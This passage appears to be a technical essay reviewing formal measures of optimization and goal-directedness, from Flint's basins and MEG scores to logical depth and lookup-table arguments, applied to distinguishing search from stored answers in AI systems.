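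The bottle cap is the standard hard case. Suppose each of 100 water molecules would have an even chance of leaving an open bottle. By Yudkowsky's measure, a cap that keeps them all in shows 100 bits of optimization. Flint excludes the cap because the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water starts inside and stays there, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A commenter on Altair's draft gave a similar reason, that the cap stops working once its surroundings change. But a funnel on top of the bottle would pass Flint's test, since water that lands anywhere on the funnel ends up inside. *Defining optimization* accepts such consequences, counting simple attractors as optimizers and reserving "agent" for the more interesting ones.

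A more serious problem for measuring a single step is that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program could minimize a function by finding its derivative symbolically and solving for where it is zero. This looks like optimization, but no intermediate estimate moves towards the target. Flint also says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. That is plausible for faces, but the definition gives little help with a feed-forward network that might be searching.

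### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by assuming that it pursues goals. Physics directly predicts the parabola of a falling stone, but assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. For a thermostat, the two explanations are about equally simple.

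They compare the explanations using Bayes' rule. Devices map inputs to outputs directly. Agents choose the best action for some utility function, apart from occasional random errors. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all agents, and *D* is the same for devices.

In their experiment, a triangle moves through a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on the kind of cell ahead and its last move. That makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a corridor, always in the same context and with one best move each time. If the corridor leads to one balloon and away from the others, *A* is 1/44 and *D* is 1/286, so the probability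 that the triangle is an agent is 87%. If the corridor leads away from all four, the probability is 0.04%, although the ten moves are the same. In the actual experiment, the formula classified the triangle as a device when it followed walls or ran in circles, and as an agent when it headed for a balloon, even if it changed target on the way.

The experimenters chose the four goals by hand. If any utility function were allowed, one could fit any path by rewarding exactly the squares on it, so the method has to give complicated goals a low prior probability. Random errors are also a poor model of real mistakes. An average chess player playing a grandmaster wants to win but loses because of bad plans.

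Orseau and colleagues accept that a system can look like an agent without planning. For example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas its goal of winning at Go can be stated in one line. The test therefore compares explanations of behaviour, and the better explanation need not describe how the system works.

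### Averaging over environments

Flint's definition also leaves out learning. Runaway global warming moves robustly towards higher temperatures, but an agent can pursue a goal in surroundings that it has to explore first. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence includes this ability by adding up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π).

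Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *V* is the agent's expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 10-bit shortest program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit shortest program.

The choice of programming language matters more here than it does for the complexity of one long string. Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any environment, there is a language that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. In that language, the program "1" produces the chosen environment, and all other working programs begin with a long run of zeros. The agent's score is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a remainder that can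 be made arbitrarily small. Weighting environments equally doesn't solve the problem. When Hibbard gave equal weight to all finite environments of the same size that never return to an earlier state, every agent got the same score, because each environment in which a move earns a high reward has a twin in which that move earns a low one.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, uses rarity instead of average reward. Imagine replacing the system with a randomly drawn program, where short programs are more likely. Its score is

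−log₂ P(a random program achieves at least the same expected utility).

Kosoy's measure is similar to Yudkowsky's, with random programs as the default. The score is low for a task that a very short program can solve, such as the Shortcut's copying, even if the target is small. When the goal is unknown, Kosoy also penalizes utility functions with long descriptions, so that making up a goal to fit the behaviour doesn't raise the score.

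### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a continuous score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a model of what someone with that utility function would do, including someone who isn't very good at it. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they take the most random policy that reaches it, since this adds no further assumptions. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β describes how consistently it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The score uses whichever β predicts the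 system best:

MEG = max over β of E[ sum over decisions of ( ln π_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions) ) ],

where π_β is the model policy and the average runs over what the system actually does.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also predicts 80%, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A coin flip gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats (natural units), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is 1 bit.

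Doubling all utilities or adding a constant to them leaves the score unchanged, because the fitted β changes to compensate. The score is zero for random behaviour and for any goal that the system can't influence. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the full 0.69 nats, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

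When there are many decisions in a row, an action's value includes what can follow from it. The algorithm works backwards from the last step *n*, where *Q* is simply the expected utility, using

*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = E[ *U*ₜ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β *Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *a*′)) ],

where *s* is the current state, *s*′ the next one, and the sum runs over the next actions *a*′. The model then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*). If the observed system earns more utility than the model, the algorithm raises β, and if it earns less, it lowers β. There is a single peak, so this finds the best value.

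If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights and β together to match the model's behaviour to the system's as closely as possible. This search can miss the best fit, so the result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while wind pushes it upwards 30% of the time. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square costs 10, and any other square costs 1. In one experiment they enlarged the goal region and scored the optimal policy each time, in nats:

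| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper attributes the falling scores in the middle column to the task getting easier, since success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well. The rise at four squares doesn't fit this pattern. The scores for an unknown utility stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares explains its path better than the real goal does. With one square, the unknown-utility score is below the known-utility score, which shows that the unknown-utility method can miss a good explanation.

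In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. With random moves 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 nats for the known utility and 26.1 for an unknown one. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. Perfect play scored 37.8 nats, so the drop to 2.4 with only 10% random moves is surprisingly large. This is probably because the model policy assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of utility, while an agent moving at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. The score therefore depends on what kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how often it makes them.

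MEG also depends heavily on which variables one includes. If the possible goals include every possible preference over a system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. A language model that always picks its top token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would get 15.6 bits per token, whatever text it produced. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment.

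### Do language models use what they can do?

A weak system can fail at a goal despite its best efforts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort with the ratio

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose randomly built towers average 15 cm, a model's abilities should allow 18 cm, and its actual towers reach 17 cm. The model gains 2 cm over random building out of the 3 cm its abilities should allow, so the ratio is 2/3.

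The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, that a model could measure any number of times. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers first tested how accurately it estimated the height of a block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally accurately in the larger task. Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with actions that went wrong 20% of the time.

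The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per setting. Most had ratios below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, said it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Long contexts didn't explain most of the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks in one conversation.

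The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures something stable. But the models could write out their reasoning before every action, so each action involved many forward passes. And the ratio measures whether a model applies its abilities, which may or may not include search.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on navigating grids with 7 to 15 squares per side. Its moves were less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

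Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent navigating a grid is goal-directed, because a wrong move may be optimal given what the agent mistakenly believes. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. This is weaker evidence of mistaken beliefs than it seems, because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal in an open grid, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look optimal.

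### Very small transformers that steer a sequence

In early 2024 an independent researcher tested a measure on transformers with 18,000 to 402,000 parameters, small enough to train many times. The researcher first trained them to predict a sequence in which a fixed formula determined each number from the previous 16, with 2% random exceptions, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. In this second phase, the model supplied every other number, and the formula produced the one after it. The model got a reward if the formula's number was 0, 2, 4 or 6, out of eight possible numbers. Other versions rewarded only two of the numbers, or six.

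The researcher measured how much the model narrowed down the next number. This was the entropy of that number when the model's output came from a different sequence, minus the entropy when the model responded to the actual sequence. If a model succeeds with probability *s*, chance would succeed with probability *p*, and the model has no preference among the successful numbers or among the failures, the difference should be

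*s* ln(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)).

Each reward had five models at each of four sizes. The success rate predicted the measured value well, though some models fell below the supposed minimum. Larger models succeeded more often and narrowed the outcome down more.

Deviations from the formula can reveal a different goal. Suppose six of the eight numbers earn a reward, and a model succeeds 85% of the time. The formula gives 0.03 nats. But if the model produces one rewarded number 85% of the time and one unrewarded number the other 15%, the entropy difference is 1.66 nats, so it is steering much more precisely than the reward requires. The researcher could use this to tell models trained for one reward from models trained for another, even when one set of rewarded numbers contained the other. This only works if one already has a candidate reward to compare with.

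### The Searcher and the Table

The Searcher scores all 1,024 candidates under *f* in each step, and the Table looks up the same answers. If we test both on all 1,024 inputs, they get these results:

| Test | Searcher | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Flint: someone changes the displayed answer | restores it at the next step | restores it at the next step |
| Orseau and colleagues: odds of being an agent | 2^8,230 to 1 | 2^8,230 to 1 |
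| Kosoy's measure | at most the length of the Searcher's program | the same |
| MEG for *f* | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Everitt and colleagues: use of abilities | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy difference, with rank as the outcome | about 10 bits | about 10 bits |

The odds in the second row assume that describing *f* takes 2,000 bits and that devices are lists of responses, as in the grid experiment. Under the device explanation, each answer has a probability of 1/1,024, and all of them together have a probability of 2^(−10,240). The agent explanation takes 2,000 bits for the goal and about 10 more for the unknown error rate. The Table is therefore almost certainly an agent according to the test, although it is in fact a list of responses.

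Each test calculates its score from the relation between inputs and outputs, which is the same for both machines. Any other score calculated from this relation must also be the same, so better statistics wouldn't break these ties. The universal intelligence measure also can't separate the machines in environments that use only these inputs.

Flint's test would separate the two machines if we disturbed their memory, but this means going beyond behaviour. It would also show, oddly, that the machine that really searches is a rather fragile optimizing system. If we overwrite the Searcher's best candidate so far with a worse one, and store the worse one's correct score, the Searcher recovers only if it hasn't yet reached the true best candidate, which is the case about half the time.

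### New inputs and new objectives

Testing the machines on new inputs can't rule out a lookup table, because for any finite list of test questions there is a table that contains all the answers. If *f* is also defined for a 1,025th input, the Searcher can handle it and the Table has no entry for it, but a larger table would have one.

The reply works if the testers choose their questions at random, after the machine is finished, from a set too large to store. With 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, a table of a trillion bits could hold answers to about 9% of them. The table's chance of answering ten random questions correctly is less than one in ten billion. If scoring every candidate is also the only way to find the best one, correct answers to new questions show that someone or something has just done the search. Bitcoin's proof of work relies on this. A miner presents a number with a rare hash value,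 and others can estimate how many attempts it takes on average to find such a number.

For most tasks, we have no guarantee that search is necessary. Success on new inputs rules out a pure lookup table, but the system may still compute its answers directly, without search. The Shortcut answers any number of new questions by copying, and AlphaGo's policy network plays well in positions that no table could have stored, without exploring a tree of moves. Arghal and colleagues found that all of a model's moves were optimal in grids without inner walls, where the simple rule of always moving closer to the goal is enough. In the most maze-like grids, where that rule often fails, 67% of its moves were optimal. The perfect score is not evidence of search, and the lower score could come from weak search or from imperfect rules.

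Changing the objective raises a similar problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. It notes that a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The Searcher can fail this test along with the Table. If a new function determines the rewards but the Searcher still scores candidates with *f*, it keeps giving the old answers. It adapts only if its scoring function changes too.

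If the objective function is inside the machine, the tester has to find it and replace it, which is no longer a behavioural test. If the objective is part of the input, as when a user gives a language model a goal in a prompt, then a new objective is just another input. A lookup table could cover 20 known objectives with 20 times as many entries. Testing an enormous number of objectives would rule out a table, but a system with good general rules might still follow a new instruction without comparing any options.

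Response time does not reliably show whether a system is searching. Although 1,024 evaluations take longer than one lookup, the Wasteful Shortcut would be just as slow as the Searcher. A standard transformer also performs the same sequence of operations on every input of a given length, so a forward pass takes about equally long whether or not the network searches.

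## Can algorithmic information theory tell search from stored answers?

The Searcher and the Table give the same answers, so they get identical scores on behavioural tests. Algorithmic information theory is the study of the programs that can produce an object, such as a list of answers. It offers ways to work out how short a program for those answers can be, and how long such a short program has to run. One can then compare a machine's own length and running time with these figures.

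### Four measures and three strings

Three strings of a million bits each show how the measures differ. One records random coin tosses, one is all zeros, and one contains the binary digits of π.

The definitions refer to a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program. *U*(*p*) is the output of program *p*, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is

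*C*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

The coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits. The zeros need at most 144 bits, the size of the 18-character Python program mentioned earlier. The digits of π need fewer than 800 bits, because a loop of under 100 characters can compute them from a series.

Levin cost adds the logarithm of the running time:

*Kt*(*x*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ time(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

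*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026, first appeared in 1984) uses natural logarithms and also defines the measure for producing *x* from a given input. In the version above, doubling the running time adds as much as making the program one bit longer. This equivalence comes from a method called universal search. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes it as running all programs at once and giving each program *p* a share 2^(−|*p*|) of the time. A program that needs *t* steps then finishes after 2^|*p*| × *t* steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is |*p*| + log₂ *t*. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes after about a billion steps in total. Levin states that trying candidates in increasing order of this measure is the fastest way to solve any problem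 whose solutions are easy to check, up to a constant factor, but that factor is enormous in practice.

Charles Bennett, a physicist, introduced logical depth in 1988. It is the running time of the fastest program among those that are close to the shortest possible length. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use the version

depth_*c*(*x*) = min { time(*p*) : |*p*| ≤ *C*(*x*) + *c* and *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

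The significance level *c* sets how many bits longer than the minimum a program may be. Without this limit every string would be shallow, because a program that quotes the string can print it quickly. Bennett's own definition is slightly different and requires a program that cannot be compressed by more than *c* bits.

Sophistication splits the description of a string into a program *p*, which captures the structure, and data *d*, which supplies the rest:

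soph_*c*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*, *d*) halts for every *d*, *U*(*p*, *d*) = *x* for some *d*, and |*p*| + |*d*| ≤ *C*(*x*) + *c* }.

Only the length of *p* counts. Requiring *p* to halt on all data rules out making *p* a general-purpose interpreter and putting the real program in *d*.

| | Coin tosses | Zeros | Digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity (bits) | about 1,000,000 | under 150 | under 800 |
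| Levin cost (bits) | about 1,000,020 | under 170 | under 840 |
| Logical depth (steps) | about 10⁶ | about 10⁶ | up to about 10¹² |
| Sophistication (bits) | a few dozen | a few dozen | under 800 |

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for the coin tosses, which have no structure. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that logical depth, however, is low for both random and trivial objects. The coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program just prints a stored copy of them. The simple loop for π takes about 10¹² steps because it updates a million-bit number about a million times. Faster methods need only billions of steps, but their programs are longer, so the depth of π falls once *c* is large enough to allow them.

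Bennett listed the digits of π among objects that show evidence of a nontrivial history. But they aren't deep by the standard of Antunes and colleagues, because strings that a program can compute efficiently are non-deep, just like random ones. A better example of a deep string is one that records which programs shorter than 20 bits halt. It has 1,048,575 bits, one for each program. Someone who knows how many of these programs halt, a number of about 20 bits, can run them side by side until that many have stopped, then mark the others as never halting. That procedure and the count together describe the string very briefly, but producing the string from them can take an astronomical time.

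Antunes and colleagues proved that depth and sophistication agree, up to terms logarithmic in the string's length, if one replaces each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting. But this scale is extremely coarse. A short loop can count to 10¹², so 10¹² steps convert to perhaps a few dozen bits, and the Searcher's 1,024 evaluations convert to even fewer. Sophistication could distinguish the halting record from π, but it is no use for measuring how much a network computes in one forward pass.

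### A short program that runs for a long time

Suppose, as when we calculated the odds in the last section, that *f* takes 2,000 bits to describe. The loop that goes through the candidates and keeps the best might take another 100, so the Searcher's program has 2,100 bits. The Table has 10,240 bits of answers plus a short instruction for looking them up, for a total of about 10,300 bits. If the number of inputs rises from 1,024 to about a million, the Table grows to more than ten million bits, while the Searcher stays almost the same size.

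Compression is the main reason to expect that training might produce an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues argue that base optimizers generally favour learned algorithms of low complexity, and so tend to select highly compressed policies. A search procedure is highly compressed because one loop and one objective replace a separate answer for each situation. The loop is short but has to run for a long time to find those answers.

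However, a feed-forward network has no loops. A basic one uses each weight once per forward pass, so a loop that runs *f* 1,024 times requires 1,024 copies of *f* in the weights. If each copy takes up 2,000 bits, the total is 2,048,000 bits, about 200 times as much as the Table. The Table then remains smaller until there are more than 204,800 inputs. Repeating an operation 1,024 times adds only 10 bits to the Levin cost of an ordinary program, but here it adds over two million.

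Copying also makes learning harder. Gradient descent adjusts each weight without coordinating it with distant parts of the network, so it must learn the loop's step separately in every place the network needs it. Conjecture also tentatively considers powerful search difficult inside current networks, because the forward pass has a fixed length and lacks the recurrence and branching that tree search requires. Nobody has proved that direct optimization needs these features.

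How much the objection matters depends on the kind of search. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so it could use a single copy of *f* to score one candidate at each of 1,024 positions, and a later attention layer could pick the best score. This works for the Searcher because its evaluations don't depend on each other. It doesn't work for a search that uses each result to decide what to try next, because a layer's output never passes through that layer again within one forward pass. A recurrent network doesn't have this limitation because it feeds its results back through the same weights.

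The word "short" is also ambiguous. A network with 1,024 identical copies of a block has many weights, but they can be described as one block and an instruction to repeat it, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity stays close to that of the original loop. The argument for compressed policies works if training favours weights with this kind of short description, and fails if it favours solutions in which few weights have to take particular values. Larger networks often generalize better than smaller ones, which suggests that the number of weights isn't what training keeps low. But this doesn't show that gradient descent can find 1,024 matching copies.

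### The contents of the Table

The Table's 10,240 bits have a short description, although they look like random data. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) states that the complexity of an output is at most the complexity of the input plus that of the program, up to a constant. Adding an outer loop over all 1,024 inputs to the Searcher's program makes it print every answer in order. If the loop takes 100 bits, the full description takes 2,200 bits, about a fifth of the length of the answers.

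The answers are also deep. By assumption, the only way to find the best candidate is to score them all, so a program of about 2,200 bits has to evaluate *f* 1,048,576 times. A longer program can do less work by storing hints. One hint per input, saying which half of the candidates contains the best, adds 1,024 bits and saves half of the evaluations. A second hint per input halves them again. Counting evaluations of *f* instead of machine steps, and assuming that the extra bits have no cleverer use, the depth of the answers depends on the significance level as follows:

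| Bits above the minimum | Evaluations for all inputs | Evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 1,024 | 524,288 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 64 |
| 7,168 | 8,192 | 8 |
| about 8,100 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has enough room to quote all the answers, so *f* is no longer needed. The programs in the middle rows combine stored knowledge with search. Conjecture points out that many game-playing systems do the same. AlphaGo, for example, uses learned predictions to start its tree search with promising moves.

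The decline can also be abrupt. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) proved in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* that for some strings, one additional bit of significance drastically reduces the depth. The largest such drop grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. A small change in significance can also reduce sophistication by three quarters of the string's length. A depth without a stated significance level is therefore close to meaningless.

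Levin cost combines length and time in one number, but gives time very little weight. The program that generates the answers has a Levin cost of about 2,230 bits if each evaluation takes 1,000 steps, compared with more than 10,300 bits for quoting the answers. Only 30 of the 2,230 bits come from the search, 20 for the million evaluations and 10 for the steps in each, so Levin cost would be a poor measure of how much search there was.

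All these calculations concern the complete list of answers, because a single answer is too short to be deep. It has only 10 bits, and a program that quotes them is far shorter than one that contains *f*. Quoting the answers takes as many bits as the Searcher's program only once there are about 210 of them. A single token from a language model is also too short to be deep, so measuring depth requires the model's outputs for many different inputs, even if the question is about a single step.

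Levin cost can be informative about a single answer if the input is given. For *f*, the program with the lowest Levin cost quotes the answer, which takes 10 bits plus a constant. In universal search, 10 bits of program correspond to 2¹⁰ guesses, exactly the number of candidates that the Searcher scores. For *g*, the program can just copy the input, so its Levin cost is only a constant. But these constants depend on the programming language and can easily be larger than 10 bits.

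### Comparing a machine with its answers

The Searcher and the Table produce the same list of answers, so the list's depth and complexity can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires measuring the length and running time of the machines. The Searcher is short and slow, while the Table is long and fast.

These two numbers don't distinguish the Searcher from the Wasteful Shortcut. The function *g* is highest for the candidate with the input's own number, but its other values can be as complicated as we like. If describing them takes 2,000 bits, the Wasteful Shortcut is about as long as the Searcher and also scores 1,024 candidates. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi mention this possibility when they say that a longer program isn't always faster, since it might perform "pointless redundant steps".

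The machines do come apart if one compares each with the shortest program that gives the same answers:

| Machine | Its length in bits | Shortest possible length | Candidates it scores per step | Candidates the shortest program scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Table | 10,300 | 2,100 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Shortcut | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasteful Shortcut | 2,150 | 50 | 1,024 | 0 |

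The Searcher is as short as possible, and no program of that length can give the answers with less work, so it needs its evaluations. The Table is 8,200 bits longer than necessary and does less work than any short program could, so it must be storing results. A much shorter program could give the Wasteful Shortcut's answers with far less work, so neither its length nor its running time improves its answers.

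For machines between the Searcher and the Table, the table of hints gives a minimum amount of work. If a machine answers every question about *f* correctly and is only 1,024 bits longer than the Searcher, it must score about 512 candidates per input on average. One can infer this from its length and behaviour, without timing it or examining its parts. The inference gets weaker as the machine gets longer, and above about 10,300 bits there is room for all the answers, so the minimum is zero. Adding 10,000 bits of useless code to the Searcher would therefore remove this evidence that it searches, without changing how it searches. A trained network can easily have so many weights that its raw size cannot be used to infer search, and researchers would have to estimate how far its description can be compressed.

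The comparison also works only if *f* has no shortcut. If a mathematician discovered a 500-bit formula that directly gives the best candidate under *f* for any input, the shortest program would be about 500 bits long and would score no candidates. The Searcher's row in the table above would then resemble the Wasteful Shortcut's, even though the machine itself hadn't changed. It would still find its answers by search, and reversing the sign of its scores would still make it output the worst candidate. So the comparison measures whether the answers require a long computation, not whether the machine uses the results of the computation it performs. Cryptographers believe that good hash functions have no shortcuts of this kind, but they can't prove it.

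### Ruling out a lookup table by its size

Length and behaviour can also rule out a table when nobody knows the shortest program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses the fact that a program that computes a function keeps the same length however many inputs one tests, while a table must grow. The post considers tables that store an encoded form of each input and each output. If such a table has *M* entries in total, and the *i*-th distinct entry occurs *n*ᵢ times, the best code makes its length

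*L* = sum over *i* of *n*ᵢ × log₂(*M*/*n*ᵢ) bits.

This is *M* times the entropy of an entry drawn at random. If a machine's program is shorter than *L* and the machine answers correctly on all the inputs tested, it isn't a table of this kind. A table with repeated outputs takes fewer bits to store, so a tester should choose inputs with varied outputs. If all inputs and outputs are different, 131 correct answers are enough to rule out a table in a program of 2,100 bits.

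This bound doesn't apply to every table. In the four-machine example, an answer's position shows which input it belongs to, so the Table doesn't need to store its inputs and takes up only about 10,300 bits. If all 1,024 outputs were different from each other and from the inputs, the formula would require 22,528 bits. A commenter raised a similar problem with tables that first transform the input into an index, and suggested counting distinct outputs instead. For tables addressed by position, we can count the 10 bits of each answer. By that count, the Searcher's answers no longer fit in its program once it has answered 211 questions.

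Even a valid bound only shows that a machine does more than look up answers. It might do a simple calculation and then consult a small table. For example, a function that squares the last digit of a number needs only ten stored squares, however many numbers one tests. The discussion also covered a program that can check an answer but can find one only by trying them all. The Searcher essentially works this way, and a length bound doesn't distinguish it from a program with a direct formula.

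Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters, since a program that computes a function is just a very good compression of the function's lookup table. The post's author replied that two AI systems that have performed equally well so far may behave differently on new inputs if one computes its answers and the other stores them. On safety, Conjecture similarly argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour, while an amortized one depends on how well its learned function generalizes.

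### The slow growth law

According to Bennett's slow growth law, as formulated in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

The basic idea of the proof is to join two programs. Suppose a short program prints *x* quickly, and a process then turns *x* into *y* in *t* steps. Running one after the other prints *y* in *t* more steps than printing *x* takes. If the combined program is close in length to the shortest one for *y*, then the depth of *y* can't be greater than that total time. The full proof must also handle processes that discard much of *x*, because the combined program may then be much longer than *y* requires.

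Bennett (1994) compares a bottle of sterile nutrient with one that contains a few bacteria. The bacteria multiply quickly, since making more of a complex object can be fast once one exists. The sterile nutrient doesn't turn into bacteria by itself, although the second law of thermodynamics would allow it. Bennett attributes this to a slow growth law, which forbids complexity from increasing quickly but allows it to build up over geological time.

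The same is true of the Table. Filling it takes more than a million evaluations of *f*, but copying it takes only about as many steps as it has bits. When the Table answers all 1,024 questions, its output is deep even though each lookup is almost instant, because the depth was already in the stored answers. Answering the questions a second time repeats the same list, and two copies are hardly deeper than one. Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, adds 10 bits for every lookup.

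For a trained network, the law means that the depth of the outputs can come from the weights, the input or the forward pass. The forward pass can't add much more depth than its running time. If a network produces deep outputs from shallow inputs in short passes, most of that depth must already have been in its weights. Training put it there, which is amortized optimization described in terms of running time.

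In a blog post, Jukic applies logical depth to the whole training process and argues that the most powerful networks combine a lot of computing time with training data that is already deep, such as text from the internet, which has a long history. Jukic calls this a very loose application, and the argument needs some corrections. The slow growth law limits how much depth training can add, but it doesn't guarantee that training adds that much. A network trained for a year to copy its input would still compute a shallow function. Training also leaves random details in the weights, which add length but not depth.

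Jukic also suggests that fully interpreting a network would take at least as much computation as training it, because there is no shortcut to logical depth. That doesn't follow from the law, because a person interpreting a network already has the deep object, the weights, and doesn't have to create it from something shallow. Interpretation may still take that much computation, but for other reasons.

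### Does every table have an optimizer in its past?

Some researchers conjecture that agent-like behaviour always implies an agent-like structure in the program, in the history that produced the program, or in the process that led someone to notice it. A large lookup table that behaves like an agent would fit this conjecture, because using an agent may be the only way to find such a table.

The third possibility covers the objection that a very short program can produce the correct table without an optimizer, by printing every possible table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits. But there are 2^10,240 such tables, so picking out the correct one by its number takes 10,240 bits. Anyone who can identify it either already has those bits or has found the answers some other way.

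Logical depth makes part of this conjecture precise. The chance of filling the Table correctly with random coin tosses is 1 in 2^10,240, which rules out luck. The slow growth law rules out a quick process that started from something shallow. A correct Table for *f* is therefore strong evidence of a long earlier computation, and since *f* has no shortcut, that computation had to search by scoring the candidates.

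The conclusion doesn't carry over to easier functions. A table for *g* also gives the best candidate every time, but a program can fill it by counting from 0 to 1,023, without ever comparing candidates. One could reply that somebody had to notice that copying works for *g*, which was a kind of search, but such a broad notion of search makes it hard to imagine a result that would refute the conjecture.

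A related line of research tries to make agent-like structure appear in the program itself by limiting the program's length. It considers all policies that perform well in a large class of environments and discards those longer than some limit, which removes large tables first. Researchers hope that the remaining policies become more agent-like as the tests get longer and the length limit gets tighter. For this to work, the environments must be hard enough. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left wall always reaches the exit, and it is shorter than any planner. The limit must also be long enough to allow an agent. This is still only a plan for a theorem, because "agent-like structure" has no agreed definition. Policies that perform perfectly without any such structure may also exist.

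### Long computations that are not searches

A long computation can be necessary without being a search. Suppose a machine applies a cryptographic hash function to its input 1,024 times in a row and outputs 10 bits of the final result. If the hash has no shortcut, the machine's answers are about as deep as the Searcher's, and its program can be the same length and take equally long to run. Any comparison between a machine and the shortest program for its answers would give the same result for both. Yet the hashing machine never considers an alternative, and it has no objective that makes one output better than another.

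The Searcher could run all its evaluations at the same time on 1,024 processors, whereas each hash in the chain needs the result of the previous one. Logical depth as defined above doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts the total number of steps on a single machine. Counting only the steps that must happen in sequence would separate the two machines, but it would give the chain the higher score, which is the wrong order for a measure of search.

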